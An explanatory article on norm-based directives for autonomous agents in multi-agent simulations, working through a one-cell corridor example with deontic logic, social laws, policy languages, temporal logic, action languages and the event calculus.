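# Norm-based directives for controlling autonomous agents in multi-agent simulations

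## What norms are and why simulated agents need them

A norm is a statement of what members of a group must, must not or may do. Researchers in artificial intelligence took the idea from law and sociology to control systems in which many programs or robots act together without anyone deciding their every move. In this field, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, restate the four properties that the classic literature requires of an agent: it runs without anyone steering it (autonomy), responds in time to changes around it (reactivity), takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness) and interacts with other agents (social ability).

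A multi-agent simulation is a computed world in which several agents act and affect one another. Time usually advances in steps. At each step, every agent observes what it can and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next state of the world from all the actions together. *Multi-Agent Systems and Simulation* (Michel, Ferber and Drogoul, 2009) distinguishes the micro level of individual agents from the macro level, where an observer sees the behaviour of the whole system. Programmers write only the micro level, so an agent can do its own job correctly while the system as a whole fails.

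### Why independent choices collide

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) illustrates the problem with mobile robots. A single robot could already navigate and pick up simple objects at the time. When several robots share a building, their planned paths cross, one robot carries off an object that another needs, and bottlenecks form. One programmer could in principle write the behaviour of all the robots together. But the paper considers a Stanford project to fill a new building with a hundred or so robots, with members of the department each programming their own. Robots would also come and go, and each arrival would mean reprogramming the rest. Alternatively, everyone could program freely and leave conflicts to be settled as they arise, by a central supervisor or by negotiation between the robots. But there would then be so many conflicts that requests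 would swamp the supervisor or the robots would have to negotiate at every step.

In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz give a more fundamental reason for norms than workload. They define a plan as guaranteeing a goal if an agent that follows it reaches the goal whatever the other agents do. At a road intersection where another agent is waiting, no plan guarantees a safe crossing, however good the planner, because the other agent can pull out at any moment. A guarantee requires restricting the waiting agent. Under a set of restrictions, each agent loses some options but benefits from the limits on the others. Too few restrictions leave the agents' plans incompatible, while too many prevent the agents from reaching their goals. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a balance the golden mean problem. Shoham and Tennenholtz's example of a bad law is a ban on all movement,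 which prevents collisions but also keeps the robots from getting where they need to go.

An example of a good norm is that each robot keeps to the right of the path. If all the robots comply, they avoid head-on collisions without a supervisor or negotiation.

### A corridor one cell wide

Keeping right needs a path with two sides. A narrower passage takes that remedy away, and it makes the problem small enough to follow by hand:

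- A corridor one cell wide and six cells long is the only link between a west room and an east room. Its cells carry the numbers 1 to 6, from west to east.
- In each time step an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is.
- Agents start in both rooms, and each has the goal of reaching the other room.
- An agent observes the three cells ahead of it and nothing further.
- Two agents in the same cell have collided, as in Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid. Two agents that try to swap neighbouring cells collide as well, since there is no room to pass.

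The aims are that no collision happens and that everyone gets through.

An agent at the western mouth observes cells 1 to 3 of the corridor, and an agent at the eastern mouth observes the rest, cells 4 to 6. Neither can observe the other, so the corridor looks empty to both and it is reasonable for each to enter. If both enter at once, they first observe each other in cells 2 and 5, and one step later they stand face to face in cells 3 and 4. If the eastern agent enters one step later, they first observe each other in cells 3 and 5, and they collide in cell 4 if both keep walking. An agent can back out only while no other agent has followed it in.

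### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Norms come in three basic kinds. An obligation states what an agent must do, a prohibition what it must not do, and a permission what it may do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with such statements, writes them with the operators **O**, **F** (for "forbidden") and **P**, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning agents, sets out. In the corridor one might write:

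- Obligation: an agent that has entered the corridor must leave it within twenty steps.
- Prohibition: an agent must not move into a cell where another agent stands.
- Permission: an agent may wait in its room for as long as it likes.

These norms are clear enough, but they do not prevent deadlock in the corridor. Two agents face to face in cells 3 and 4 can obey the prohibition by standing still, and if neither backs out, each breaks the obligation twenty steps after entering. The prohibition as worded also does not cover two agents stepping into the empty cell 4 at the same moment.

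*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) follows the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, for whom a prescription should indicate its subjects, the action it concerns, the circumstances in which it applies, and its mood, meaning whether it obliges, permits or prohibits. For the prohibition above, the subjects are all agents, the action is moving into a cell, and the circumstance is that another agent stands there. In a simulation, the circumstance tends to cause the most trouble, because agents can act only on circumstances they can observe. Shoham and Tennenholtz make the same point about a law against dropping garbage in public places, which assumes that people can recognise both.

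A programmer can treat an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour because it rules something out, but a permission rules nothing out. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) gives this as one reason for not reducing norms to constraints.

Permission also differs from power. Andrighetto and colleagues borrow the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry two people of different religions unless they promise to raise their children in its faith. If he marries them without the promise, he has acted without permission and may face a reprimand, but the marriage is valid. Whether it is valid depends on a constitutive norm, which defines what counts as what, in this case which ceremony counts as a marriage. Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which are what people usually mean by "norms".

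### What a norm is not

The corridor's walls are a physical constraint. An agent cannot walk through them, so the question of compliance does not arise. A norm, by contrast, leaves the agent able to do the wrong thing. Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate the difference with trains. A rule against riding without a ticket is a norm, but a gate that opens only for a valid ticket turns the rule into a physical constraint. Making violations impossible in this way is called regimentation, whereas a sanction is a penalty that follows a violation. Regimentation works for many prohibitions but rarely for obligations, since a gate can block an action but cannot make an autonomous agent perform one. It is more tempting in a simulation than on a railway, because the programmer controls the physics and can have the simulator reject any forbidden move. Doing so replaces the norm with a physical constraint,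 and the experiment can no longer show what happens when an agent breaks the rule.

A goal is a state that an agent tries to bring about, such as being in the other room. Norms can restrict how an agent pursues its goals, but Castelfranchi (2013) argues that they also give it goals it did not have before. For example, an obligation to report a blocked corridor would give the agent a goal that does not come from its task of crossing to the other room.

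Conventions are harder to separate from norms, and the literature disagrees on how to do it. Andrighetto and colleagues treat a convention as a generally accepted standard, usually simpler than a norm and with little or no punishment for breaking it. Regular behaviour alone is not enough, since everyone sleeps and breathes but neither is a convention. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention that later became law. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, reject defining either norms as a kind of convention or conventions as a kind of norm, arguing that the two differ in concept and function. *From conventions to prescriptions. Towards an integrated view of norms* instead tries to connect them, with a hypothesis about how agents move from perceiving regularities to believing that one ought to do something.

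The dispute matters in practice to someone reading a simulation log. The log may show that agents from the west nearly always go first, but whether that is a norm depends on things a log of movements does not contain. In *Simulation and NorMAS*, a chapter of the same 2013 volume, Balke, Cranefield and colleagues consider two of these most important: the agents expect the behaviour of one another, and it usually carries reward or punishment.

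In the everyday sense, a command goes from one party to another on one occasion. "Back up two cells" is a command, and it no longer applies once the agent has backed up. A norm applies to anyone who meets its conditions, whenever they meet them. Still, commands and norms are more alike than this suggests. Conte and Castelfranchi, in *The Mental Path of Norms*, propose a notion of external, impersonal commands that would cover both norms and conventions. On that view, a norm is roughly a command that nobody in particular gives.

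The prohibition on entering an occupied cell doesn't specify whether an agent should wait, back up or turn round. To act on the prohibition, the agent needs a directive, which *Implementing Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Systems* (Bennett, 2013) defines as a local rule specifying an action for the agent's current state.

### The 2006 definition

Boella and colleagues wanted a definition that distinguished norms from ordinary program rules. They define a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems, in which agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms". The normative systems also specify how, and how far, the agents can modify those norms. Jones and Carmo had earlier described a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms. Boella and colleagues found this too general, because a normative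 system does not contain the agents, and objected that it left out the agents' control over the norms.

The definition makes no assumption about how an agent works inside, but read strictly, it excludes some agents that behave well. It rules out corridor agents whose code never produces a step into an occupied cell, because they have nothing to decide and the norm exists only in the programmer's mind. A strict reading also excludes Shoham and Tennenholtz's law-abiding robots, although Boella and colleagues cite social laws (restrictions on action that designers fix before the system runs) as one way of reconciling individual autonomy with the efficiency of the whole system.

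Andrighetto and colleagues later loosened the condition that norms be "explicitly represented". On a strong reading, the agents and the system must both contain the norms in declarative form, as statements that a program can inspect. On a weak reading, the norms need only appear in the specification of the overall system. They prefer the strong reading when the concern is that every design requirement will end up being called a norm. The weak reading suits an engineer who needs to check whether a system complies with a list of norms, as much practical work requires.

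### A test bed for agents or a model of people

How much of this apparatus a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Michel and colleagues distinguish between using simulation to design agent systems and using agents to build artificial laboratories.

The older examples on the design side come from distributed problem solving. Around 1980 Smith devised the Contract Net, a protocol that lets the nodes of a network negotiate how to divide tasks, and tested it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. Real sensors would have been expensive, and their faults would have made the results harder to interpret. Lesser and Corkill's vehicle-monitoring test bed, which ran from 1981 to 1991, let researchers vary the network and the task to compare designs. Bennett built the simulator Sinatra in the same tradition, to test how well directives manage agents.

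The agents in an artificial laboratory represent things that already exist, such as insects, households or drivers. *Agent Based Social Simulation* (Davidsson, 2002) gives the usual reasons for building one: researchers can run experiments that would be impossible on a real society, and they must make their theories exact, because the program will not run until every parameter has a value.

The two uses place different demands on a norm. An engineer with a test bed wants to know whether the system works if the agents follow the norm, and can write compliance into the code, so any violation is a bug. Tennenholtz (1998) states that the theory of artificial social systems assumes agents will obey the law the designer supplies. A model of society, however, has to explain violations. Balke and colleagues describe the file-sharing network Gnutella, where an informal norm held that anyone who downloads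 a file should make it available to others, but one study found that 70% of the participants shared nothing. A simulation in which every agent obeys the norm could not reproduce that figure. The simulation needs agents that find out about the norm and weigh whether to follow it, and other agents that notice violations and react. If most agents ignore the norm, the sociologist may have an accurate finding, even though an engineer would consider the design a failure.

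Designers can less safely assume that agents will obey norms when the agents have different owners. Tennenholtz concedes that where each agent has its own designer, some laws may seem irrational to obey. Gnutella, for example, was an engineered system, but its users had their own interests. A warehouse operator who owns every robot in a corridor can reasonably assume they will obey, but if two competing firms share the corridor, the operator has to allow for a firm that programs its robots to push in.

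### From social laws to language models

Von Wright published on deontic logic, the logic of norms, in 1951. Social laws, which steer artificial agents by restricting the actions open to them, date from the early 1990s. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992), presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, built on work by Moses and Tennenholtz. Electronic institutions followed around 2001. These are machine-readable sets of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. A symposium in April 2005 led to the 2006 definition, and seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012 built a research community around the subject. In 2013, Bennett still found very few norm-governed systems beyond theoretical examples.

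Language-model agents, whose actions a large language model chooses by reading text, have since revived the old questions. Bădică and colleagues report experiments in which groups of such agents settled on shared naming conventions in a coordination game, though no one coordinated them centrally or programmed the convention in. They also relay a complaint from within the field that many systems now sold as multi-agent lack real autonomy and social interaction and repeat problems that earlier work had already addressed. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) draws directly on that earlier work for agents that would help run buildings. It argues that building regulations, leases and carbon budgets are already norms, but that existing software checks a design against them once, before construction, while agents that make decisions every day need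 continuous checks on their behaviour.

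## Directives, or norms turned into rules for action

A directive consists of a condition and an action. When the condition holds in the agent's current state, the agent performs the action. "If another agent stands in the next cell, stay where you are" is a directive. It is local, meaning an agent can apply it using only its own observations.

Agent programmers also write rules of this form that don't implement a norm. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* uses such rules to make a robot clean a small grid. One rule moves the robot forward if it is in the corner square, faces north and finds no dirt there, and another makes it turn right at the end of the column. Bennett uses "directives" to mean the means of implementing norms, so these cleaning rules are not directives in his sense.

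A norm classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. Craven's *Policies, Norms and Actions* models a system as a graph of states and transitions, in which norms colour each state and transition green (compliant) or red (in violation). The colouring removes nothing from the graph, so red transitions can still happen. Policies determine whether an action that an agent requests goes ahead, and they do change the graph. Craven summarises the difference as "Norms regulate, policies regiment". A directive works like a policy for the agent that runs it, but it does not constrain agents that lack it.

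An obligation can resemble a goal. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), an agent in the role of cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within the next 20 steps. This obligation sets a state to reach and a deadline, without specifying how to reach it. A directive has to specify the action for the current step, such as walking towards the river if it is far away or cleaning it if it is adjacent. One obligation may therefore need several directives, and an agent that follows them does not need to represent the goal.

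### Translating the corridor's norms

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) writes a norm as three items: whether it obliges or prohibits, the condition under which it is relevant, and the action it controls. One example forbids robots to move into occupied offices, which is close to the corridor's ban on stepping into an occupied cell. A designer can turn norms into directives as follows:

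- An obligation already names the action, so the directive is "if the condition holds, perform the action". If the action takes many steps, the directive names the next one.
- A prohibition names only an action to leave out. It becomes a filter: the agent checks whether the action it is about to take is forbidden and, if so, performs a fallback action instead.
- A permission leaves the choice open, and the agent's own preference or a default settles it.

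*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) similarly says that an obligation motivates the agent to execute a specific action and a prohibition inhibits it from executing one. The designer adds the fallback action, since the ban on entering an occupied cell does not specify one.

The corridor's original three norms did not prevent deadlock. The following illustration, which is not Bennett's own example, adds an obligation to give way. An agent in a room gives way to an oncoming agent already in the corridor, and if two agents meet inside, the one heading east gives way. The prohibition now also covers an empty cell that an oncoming agent could enter in the same step. Assume that an agent can tell which way another agent is facing and counts one that faces it as oncoming, and that agents waiting in a room do not block the mouth of the corridor. At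 each step, every agent goes down this list and acts on the first line whose condition holds:

1. In the corridor, heading east, with an oncoming agent in sight: step back one cell.
2. In a room, with an oncoming agent in sight in the corridor: stay.
3. With any agent in the next corridor cell, or an oncoming agent in the corridor two cells ahead: stay.
4. In the corridor: step forward.
5. In a room: enter the corridor or stay, as the agent prefers.

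Directives 1 and 2 come from the obligation to give way, directive 3 from the prohibition, and directive 4 from the obligation to leave the corridor within twenty steps. Line 5 records the permission to wait, which is not strictly a directive because it specifies no single action.

The order matters because the agents would walk into each other if directive 4 were at the top. Other translations of norms into rules also rely on priorities. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) turns each norm into three production rules (if-then rules that a program applies whenever their conditions match) and ranks the rules for exceptions above the rules for norms.

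Suppose one agent enters from the west in step 1 and another from the east in step 2, so that they first observe each other after step 3, when they are in cells 3 and 5.

| Step | Agent from the west | Agent from the east |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | moves to cell 3 (directive 4) | moves to cell 5 (directive 4) |
| 4 | backs into cell 2 (directive 1) | stays in cell 5 (directive 3) |
| 5 | backs into cell 1 (directive 1) | moves to cell 4 (directive 4) |
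| 6 | backs into the west room (directive 1) | moves to cell 3 (directive 4) |
| 7 | stays in the room (directive 2) | moves to cell 2 (directive 4) |
| 8 | stays in the room (directive 2) | moves to cell 1 (directive 4) |
| 9 | stays in the room (directive 2) | reaches the west room (directive 4) |
| 10 | enters cell 1 again (line 5) | |

The agent from the west then crosses without meeting anyone and reaches the east room in step 16, nine steps later than if it had been alone. The other agent is delayed by one step.

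The same rules fail if a third agent follows the first one in from the west. The third agent can enter cell 1 in step 3 because the first is walking away from it. In step 4, the first agent backs into cell 2 under directive 1 while the third steps forward into the same cell under directive 4, and they collide. The first agent does not observe the cells behind it, and the third is still too far away to observe the agent from the east.

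### Checking the rules against the norm

A designer can look for such gaps before running the system by listing every state and transition that the rules allow. Craven does this by computer for four rooms arranged in a square, with doors between neighbouring rooms. A man and a woman can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the norm is that they must not be alone together in a room. If every physically possible move could go ahead, 28 transitions would lead to a red state, one that violates the norm.

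Craven tries three sets of rules for this norm. The first lets the man go anywhere except clockwise into the top-left room, and lets the woman enter any room without a man in it. It removes only 2 of the 28 transitions. The second also bars the man from entering the woman's room. It keeps the woman where she is if she is alone and neither neighbouring room has a man in it, because otherwise the two could walk into the same empty room from opposite sides. Five transitions to red states remain, and in all five the system is already in a red state and stays there. The pair can therefore no longer enter a forbidden state, but nothing makes them leave if they start in one.

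The third set adds two obligations. When the man and the woman are alone together, the man must move clockwise if the rules allow it. If they don't, the woman must move anticlockwise. No transitions to red states remain. The corridor similarly needs both kinds of rule, because directive 3 stops two agents from colliding but would leave them standing there, and directive 1 separates them.

Craven wrote all three sets by hand and leaves open how to derive such rules from norms. The example has only two agents and four rooms, and the number of states to check grows quickly with each added agent.

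### Bennett's thesis and Sinatra

Craven built the software for these checks with Marek Sergot, who also supervised Bennett's doctoral thesis at Imperial College London. The thesis describes how autonomous agents can use directives to take a set of norms into account when deciding what to do. Bennett tried this out in the Sinatra simulator.

Bennett began with directives for managing interactions between agents. The thesis found that agents relying only on local rules will encounter situations where those rules cannot produce the desired behaviour of the whole system. The corridor with a third agent is one such situation. The first agent needs to know what is behind it, and the third needs to know why the first is about to reverse, but neither can observe this from its position.

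Bennett uses controllers for interactions that directives fail to handle. A controller sees the whole interaction and tells each agent how to act. In the corridor, it could order the third agent out before the first one backs up. The agents can still use directives everywhere else, which limits the central controller's work.

Bennett investigated using an existing planning tool to produce a controller's instructions. Such a tool typically takes a description of the current state, the available actions and a desired state, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the desired one. For the corridor, it would receive the positions of all the agents and return a series of moves. The designer does not have to foresee each configuration and write a directive for it, because the search starts from whatever configuration has arisen.

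Bennett also investigated whether directives can do more than keep agents out of one another's way, by coordinating them to achieve a global objective more effectively. In the corridor, such a directive might send agents through in groups so that the traffic changes direction less often. The thesis ends with a case study in which directives determine the actions of autonomous mobile robots.

### Policy rules in distributed systems

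Managers of computer networks use rules that look much like directives. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, by Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, describes Ponder, a language developed at Imperial College for writing such rules for networks and distributed systems. A Ponder obligation policy specifies an event, the party that must respond and the actions to take. In one example, three consecutive failed logins with the same user name trigger the policy, and the security administrator (a person or a program) disables the account and logs the name.

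The main difference from a directive is the trigger, which is a momentary event such as a failed login rather than a state that can last for many steps, such as "an oncoming agent is in sight". The difference is not fundamental, because Craven's obligation policies work in the same way but accept any combination of current conditions as a trigger, with or without an event.

Ponder also separates prohibitions by who applies them. A negative authorisation policy forbids an action, and an access-control component on the target's computer blocks it. Under a refrain policy, the party that would perform the action holds itself back. Damianou and colleagues give the example of test engineers who must not disclose results to analysts or developers while testing is in progress. The analysts would probably be happy to receive the results, so the policy cannot depend on them to refuse. Directive 3 in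 the corridor resembles a refrain policy because the agent applies it to itself and nothing in the cell ahead would stop it. Unlike a refrain policy, directive 3 also specifies what the agent should do instead of the excluded action.

### Guidance for planning agents

Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, use "directive" for something looser. In their simulated disaster-relief task force, a human supervisor manages agents that control trucks and helicopters, and one directive is to use helicopters for surveys in west coast sectors. Each agent has beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) and a library of plans. The supervisor's guidance filters out plans that do not fit, and the agent picks one of the rest.

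Guidance is therefore advice that an agent can do without. If the supervisor withdrew all of it, the trucks and helicopters would continue their tasks, perhaps less well, whereas a corridor agent without its directives would have no way to decide what to do.

Myers and Morley found two ways in which a pure filter can leave an agent with no plan. The first is a conflict, in which one piece of guidance recommends a plan and another forbids it. The second can happen even when the guidance is consistent. For example, suppose the supervisor tells agents to take on medical emergencies that affect more than five people, and such an emergency occurs while every vehicle is busy. The only plan the agent could carry out is to ignore the emergency, which the guidance forbids.

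They handle contradictions by giving each piece of guidance a priority. The agent scores a plan by adding the priorities of the guidance it satisfies and subtracting those of the guidance it violates, so it can always choose a plan if it has at least one to score. When a vehicle is busy, the agent also builds plans that first pause or abandon the current task. It considers these plans only if the new task has at least the same priority and the current one is not nearly finished. They provide the fallback that the filter lacked, though the designers had to hand-write the procedures for dropping a task safely.

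### Choosing among permitted acts

A different design lets the agent keep its own preferences and uses norms only to narrow its options. Odelstad and Boman (2004), in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*, define it in two steps. For an agent ω in state s, let A(ω, s) be the acts open to it. The permissible acts are those left after removing the prohibited ones:

Δ(ω, s) = A(ω, s) \ Prohibited(ω, s)

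The agent then chooses from the best of the permissible acts, where x ≽ y means that it likes x at least as much as y:

Γ(ω, s) = {x ∈ Δ(ω, s) : x ≽ y for all y ∈ Δ(ω, s)}

Whether an act is prohibited depends on the state it leads to. Take some condition d, such as "the two robots are in the same square". If the agent must see to it that d holds, every act after which d is false is prohibited. If it must see to it that d does not hold, every act after which d is true is prohibited. If it may bring d about or leave things as they are, but may not undo d, only acts that turn d from true to false are prohibited. If it has full freedom over d, nothing is prohibited. Odelstad and Boman distinguish seven such positions, and in each of them the norm works by ruling out acts, even when it is an obligation.

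In one example, a team of robots collects nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot is at the center of a three-by-three protected area, and the norms limit how much these areas may overlap. When one robot is three squares due west of another, their areas do not overlap, but if the first robot stepped east, they would overlap by three squares, which the norms forbid. The robot therefore chooses the permitted move it most prefers, and its preferences depend on the waste collected.

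In the corridor, this design gives a different result from the directives. When an agent in cell 3 meets an oncoming agent in cell 5, the prohibition removes the step forward, but the agent can still stay or back up. An agent that wants to reach the other room will prefer to stay, so the norm to give way must also eliminate staying to make it back up. If the norms eliminate every act, the set Γ is empty, as happens with contradictory guidance.

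The agent also has to predict the result of each act. Odelstad and Boman make this easy by letting the agents move one at a time, so the state and the act together determine the next state. In the corridor, the agents move at the same time, so the result of a step also depends on what the other agent does.

### Whether executing a directive is following a norm

An agent that only executes directives complies with the norm as long as the directives are right, but it does not follow the norm in the sense of the 2006 definition, which requires agents to be able to decide whether to comply.

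Suppose the owner of the building announces that agents heading west must give way from now on. An agent that represents the norm could adjust when told, but the directive-driven agent would keep backing out of the corridor until a programmer rewrote directive 1. It seems fair to say that the agent complies with the norm but only its designer follows it. Odelstad and Boman's agents come closer to following norms, since replacing the norms changes what they do while their preferences stay the same. But they always choose a permitted act, so they cannot decide to break a norm either, which would require weighing compliance against their other aims.

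For many simulations, compliance is enough, and directives achieve it with little computation. A corridor agent checks at most five conditions per step and predicts nothing. Apart from the choice in line 5, it does the same thing whenever it observes the same situation, so a designer can repeat a faulty run and find the rule responsible. Someone who did not write the rules can read them, and software like Craven's can check small sets of them exhaustively. Damianou and colleagues add that keeping policies separate from the rest of a program lets administrators change how a system behaves without changing its implementation.

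The weakness of a directive is that it omits the reason for the norm. Suppose the agent from the east breaks down in cell 5, still facing west. The other agent backs up as far as cell 1, where it can no longer see the broken-down agent. Directive 4 then moves it forward to cell 2, where it sees the agent again, and directive 1 moves it back. It moves between the two cells forever and breaks the obligation to leave the corridor within twenty steps, although it has executed every directive correctly. The reason for giving way is to let the other agent through. An agent that represented this reason could work out that nobody was coming through and return to its room to report the blockage.

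## Norms written as explicit statements, and what to do when they conflict

The agent that kept stepping between cells 1 and 2 violated an obligation that was not in its program. Software can detect such a violation only if someone writes the obligation separately from the directives, in a form the software can read.

### The parts of a norm

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a format with four entries: a condition, an obligation or prohibition with its content, a deadline and a sanction. In this format, the norm on leaving the corridor looks like this:

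(entered, **O**(outside), late, fined)

The format leaves the addressee implicit. Spelled out in full, the parts are:

- Addressee: any agent.
- Activating condition: the agent has just entered the corridor.
- Type: obligation.
- Content: the agent is outside the corridor.
- Deadline: twenty steps after it entered.
- Sanction: the agent loses five points. (The corridor's norms had no sanctions until now.)

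The norm's content here is a state, but it can also be an action or a pattern of behaviour over time. A norm can also apply to a group, for example by limiting an elevator to eight people at once. *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues) discusses two richer formats. Between them, they add the norm's beneficiaries, rewards, exceptions, a way of detecting violations and a plan for repairing the damage.

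### From inactive to fulfilled or violated

An obligation is inactive until its condition holds. It then stays in force, even if the condition stops holding, until the agent fulfils it or the deadline arrives. The agent from the west that backed out to let another through, and then crossed, goes through this cycle twice:

| Step | Agent from the west | Obligation to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in the west room | inactive |
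| 1 | enters cell 1 | in force, deadline step 21 |
| 6 | backs into the west room | fulfilled |
| 7–9 | waits in the west room | inactive |
| 10 | enters cell 1 again | in force, deadline step 30 |
| 16 | reaches the east room | fulfilled |

An agent that backs out of the corridor fulfils the obligation, which only requires it to be "outside the corridor". A designer who wants agents to cross has to write "in the other room" instead.

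If the agent had stopped in cell 3, facing another agent, it would have violated the obligation in step 21 and lost five points. Under the definition that Alechina, Dastani and Logan use, the obligation then lapses unless its condition holds again, so the agent could stand there for another hundred steps without losing more points. If the condition were "is in the corridor" rather than "has just entered", the obligation would come back into force immediately with its deadline already past, and the agent would lose points in every step.

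To detect the violation, a program has to evaluate the norm over a run, meaning a sequence of states, because a single state doesn't show when the agent entered the corridor. An agent in cell 3 at step 21 is late if it entered at step 1 but not if it entered at step 18. For a prohibition, by contrast, the deadline ends the ban, and the agent violates it by reaching the forbidden state before then.

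### The norm in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In its linear form, LTL, a formula is true or false of a whole run. The main operators are:

- X p: p holds in the next state.
- □p: p holds in this state and all later ones.
- ◇p: p holds in this state or some later one.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

The corridor norm becomes:

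□(entered → (¬late U outside))

Whenever an agent enters, "late" must stay false until the agent leaves. LTL has no clock, so the model needs a timer that makes "late" true twenty steps after entry.

A program called a model checker can determine whether every possible run of a model of the system satisfies the formula. For LTL, checking time grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. Norms like this one are short, so the size of the model is usually the bigger problem.

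A program can also check a run before it ends. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a method with three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the norm, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the corridor norm, the verdict changes to "violated" in step 21 of the standoff. It can never change to "satisfied", because an agent could always enter again and stay too long.

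### The norm as a colouring of states and transitions

An action language describes which facts each action changes, and software turns the description into a graph of states and transitions. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, extends an existing action language, C+, with laws about what is not permitted. These laws produce green and red graphs like the one Craven used for the four rooms. In simplified notation, the corridor norm needs three laws:

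- entering **causes** timer = 0
- remaining inside **causes** timer = n + 1 **if** timer = n, up to 20
- **not-permitted** inside ∧ timer = 20

States and transitions are green unless a law makes them red, but a green transition from a green state must lead to a green state. Sergot illustrates this constraint with a bank that forbids negative balances and forbids withdrawals when the balance is zero or less. Neither law explicitly forbids withdrawing 20 euros from a balance of 10, but the constraint makes that withdrawal red because it leads from a green state to a red one. Depositing 10 euros when the balance is −20 remains green, although the account is still overdrawn afterwards.

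In the corridor, the constraint marks transitions red too late. When an agent is in cell 3 with its timer at 19, every available move is red because none gets it out in one step. Staying in cell 3 when the timer read 17 made the violation unavoidable, but that transition is green.

Sergot also gives an example similar to the corridor, in which two trains run in opposite directions on a double track that narrows to a single track in a tunnel. Neither train may enter the tunnel unless the other has just come out. Software translates the description into a logical formula and searches for a green transition from a collision-free state to a collision. It finds none, so trains that obey the law never collide. The graph also contains the red transitions, so a designer can examine what happens when a train disobeys.

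The language handles deadlines poorly, and Sergot calls the encoding of delays and deadlines "awkward at best". A law can relate only states that are one step apart, so information about earlier states has to be stored in an extra variable such as the timer, which can multiply the number of states by about twenty for every agent.

Transitions in (C+)++ also belong to the system as a whole, so a red transition does not show which agent was at fault. *Agent strands in the action language nC+* (Craven and Sergot, 2008) addresses this with a successor language that separates each agent's contribution to a transition. A designer can then describe an unacceptable system state that arises even though no agent did anything wrong. *A unified logical framework* builds on nC+ to connect norms about states with norms about actions.

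### The norm as rules over events

The event calculus is a logic for working out what is true at a given time from a record of events. An event can initiate a fact, which then persists until another event terminates it. The corridor norm takes three rules:

- enter(A) **initiates** obliged(A, T + 20) **at** T
- leave(A) **terminates** obliged(A, D) **at** T
- violated(A) **holds at** T **if** obliged(A, D) **holds at** T and T > D

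Here A is an agent, T the current step and D the deadline. A fact that ends in step 21 still counts as true in that step, so the last rule cannot report a violation before step 22.

Artikis and Pitt apply the event calculus to committee votes in *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*. Their program reads a record of twelve events, from the opening of the session to its close. One voter changes sides, which makes the result two to one in favour of the motion, but the chair declares it lost. After each event, the program lists what every member has the power, permission or obligation to do. It determines that the chair was obliged to declare the motion carried, and it records a sanction. The program needs only the events that occurred, so it doesn't have to build a graph of everything that could happen. Other versions of the event calculus also support planning and proofs of general properties.

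García-Camino and colleagues use if-then rules that add and delete facts, and they store deadlines as constraints such as T < D. One rule finds obligations whose deadline has passed, fines the agent 20 euros and records the sanction so that the agent does not pay twice. Another extends an obligation's deadline during the run by replacing the constraint. Their program can predict the outcome of a sequence of events, but it cannot search for a sequence that leads to a desired state or reconstruct unknown earlier facts.

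### Counts-as rules

All three versions depend on whether an agent has entered the corridor, but a simulator may store only coordinates. A counts-as rule connects the two by specifying that moving from a room into cell 1 or cell 6 counts as entering. The agent's coordinates are a physical fact, while "entered" is an institutional fact, which holds only because a rule defines it. Counts-as rules are the machine-readable form of constitutive norms, such as the one that determined whether the priest's ceremony was a valid marriage.

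The rules become more useful when the institutional act has no obvious physical form. Suppose agents can reserve the corridor by radio, and sending the message counts as a reservation only if no other agent holds one. An agent that sends the message after another has reserved the corridor has performed the physical act but reserved nothing. Because power differs from permission, (C+)++ has separate laws for each. In Sergot's example, a boy of ten has no legal power to offer his father's car for sale, but his father can still forbid him to try.

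A violation can itself be an institutional fact. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a library example in which having an overdue book counts as a violation, and another rule attaches a fine to that violation. Any obligation to bring about p can likewise be written as the rule "not-p counts as a violation".

Researchers disagree about whether counts-as rules should allow exceptions. Suppose that raising a hand counts as starting a race, but the race cannot start because the track is too wet. In Sergot's language, every raising of the hand is also a start, so it follows that the starter cannot raise a hand. Some researchers therefore want the counts-as relation itself to allow exceptions. Sergot instead says the rule is wrong and should read "raising a hand counts as starting the race if the track is fit". This keeps the logic simple, but the designer has to think of every such condition,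 though an absurd result like this one reveals that a condition is missing.

### Obligations that follow a violation

Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after an agent has broken another norm. In an example from Alechina, Dastani and Logan, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days. If the customer misses that deadline, they must pay with 5% interest within 15 days, and if they miss that one too, they must pay with 10% interest within a month. A corridor version is "An agent must not enter while an oncoming agent is inside. If it enters anyway, it must back out."

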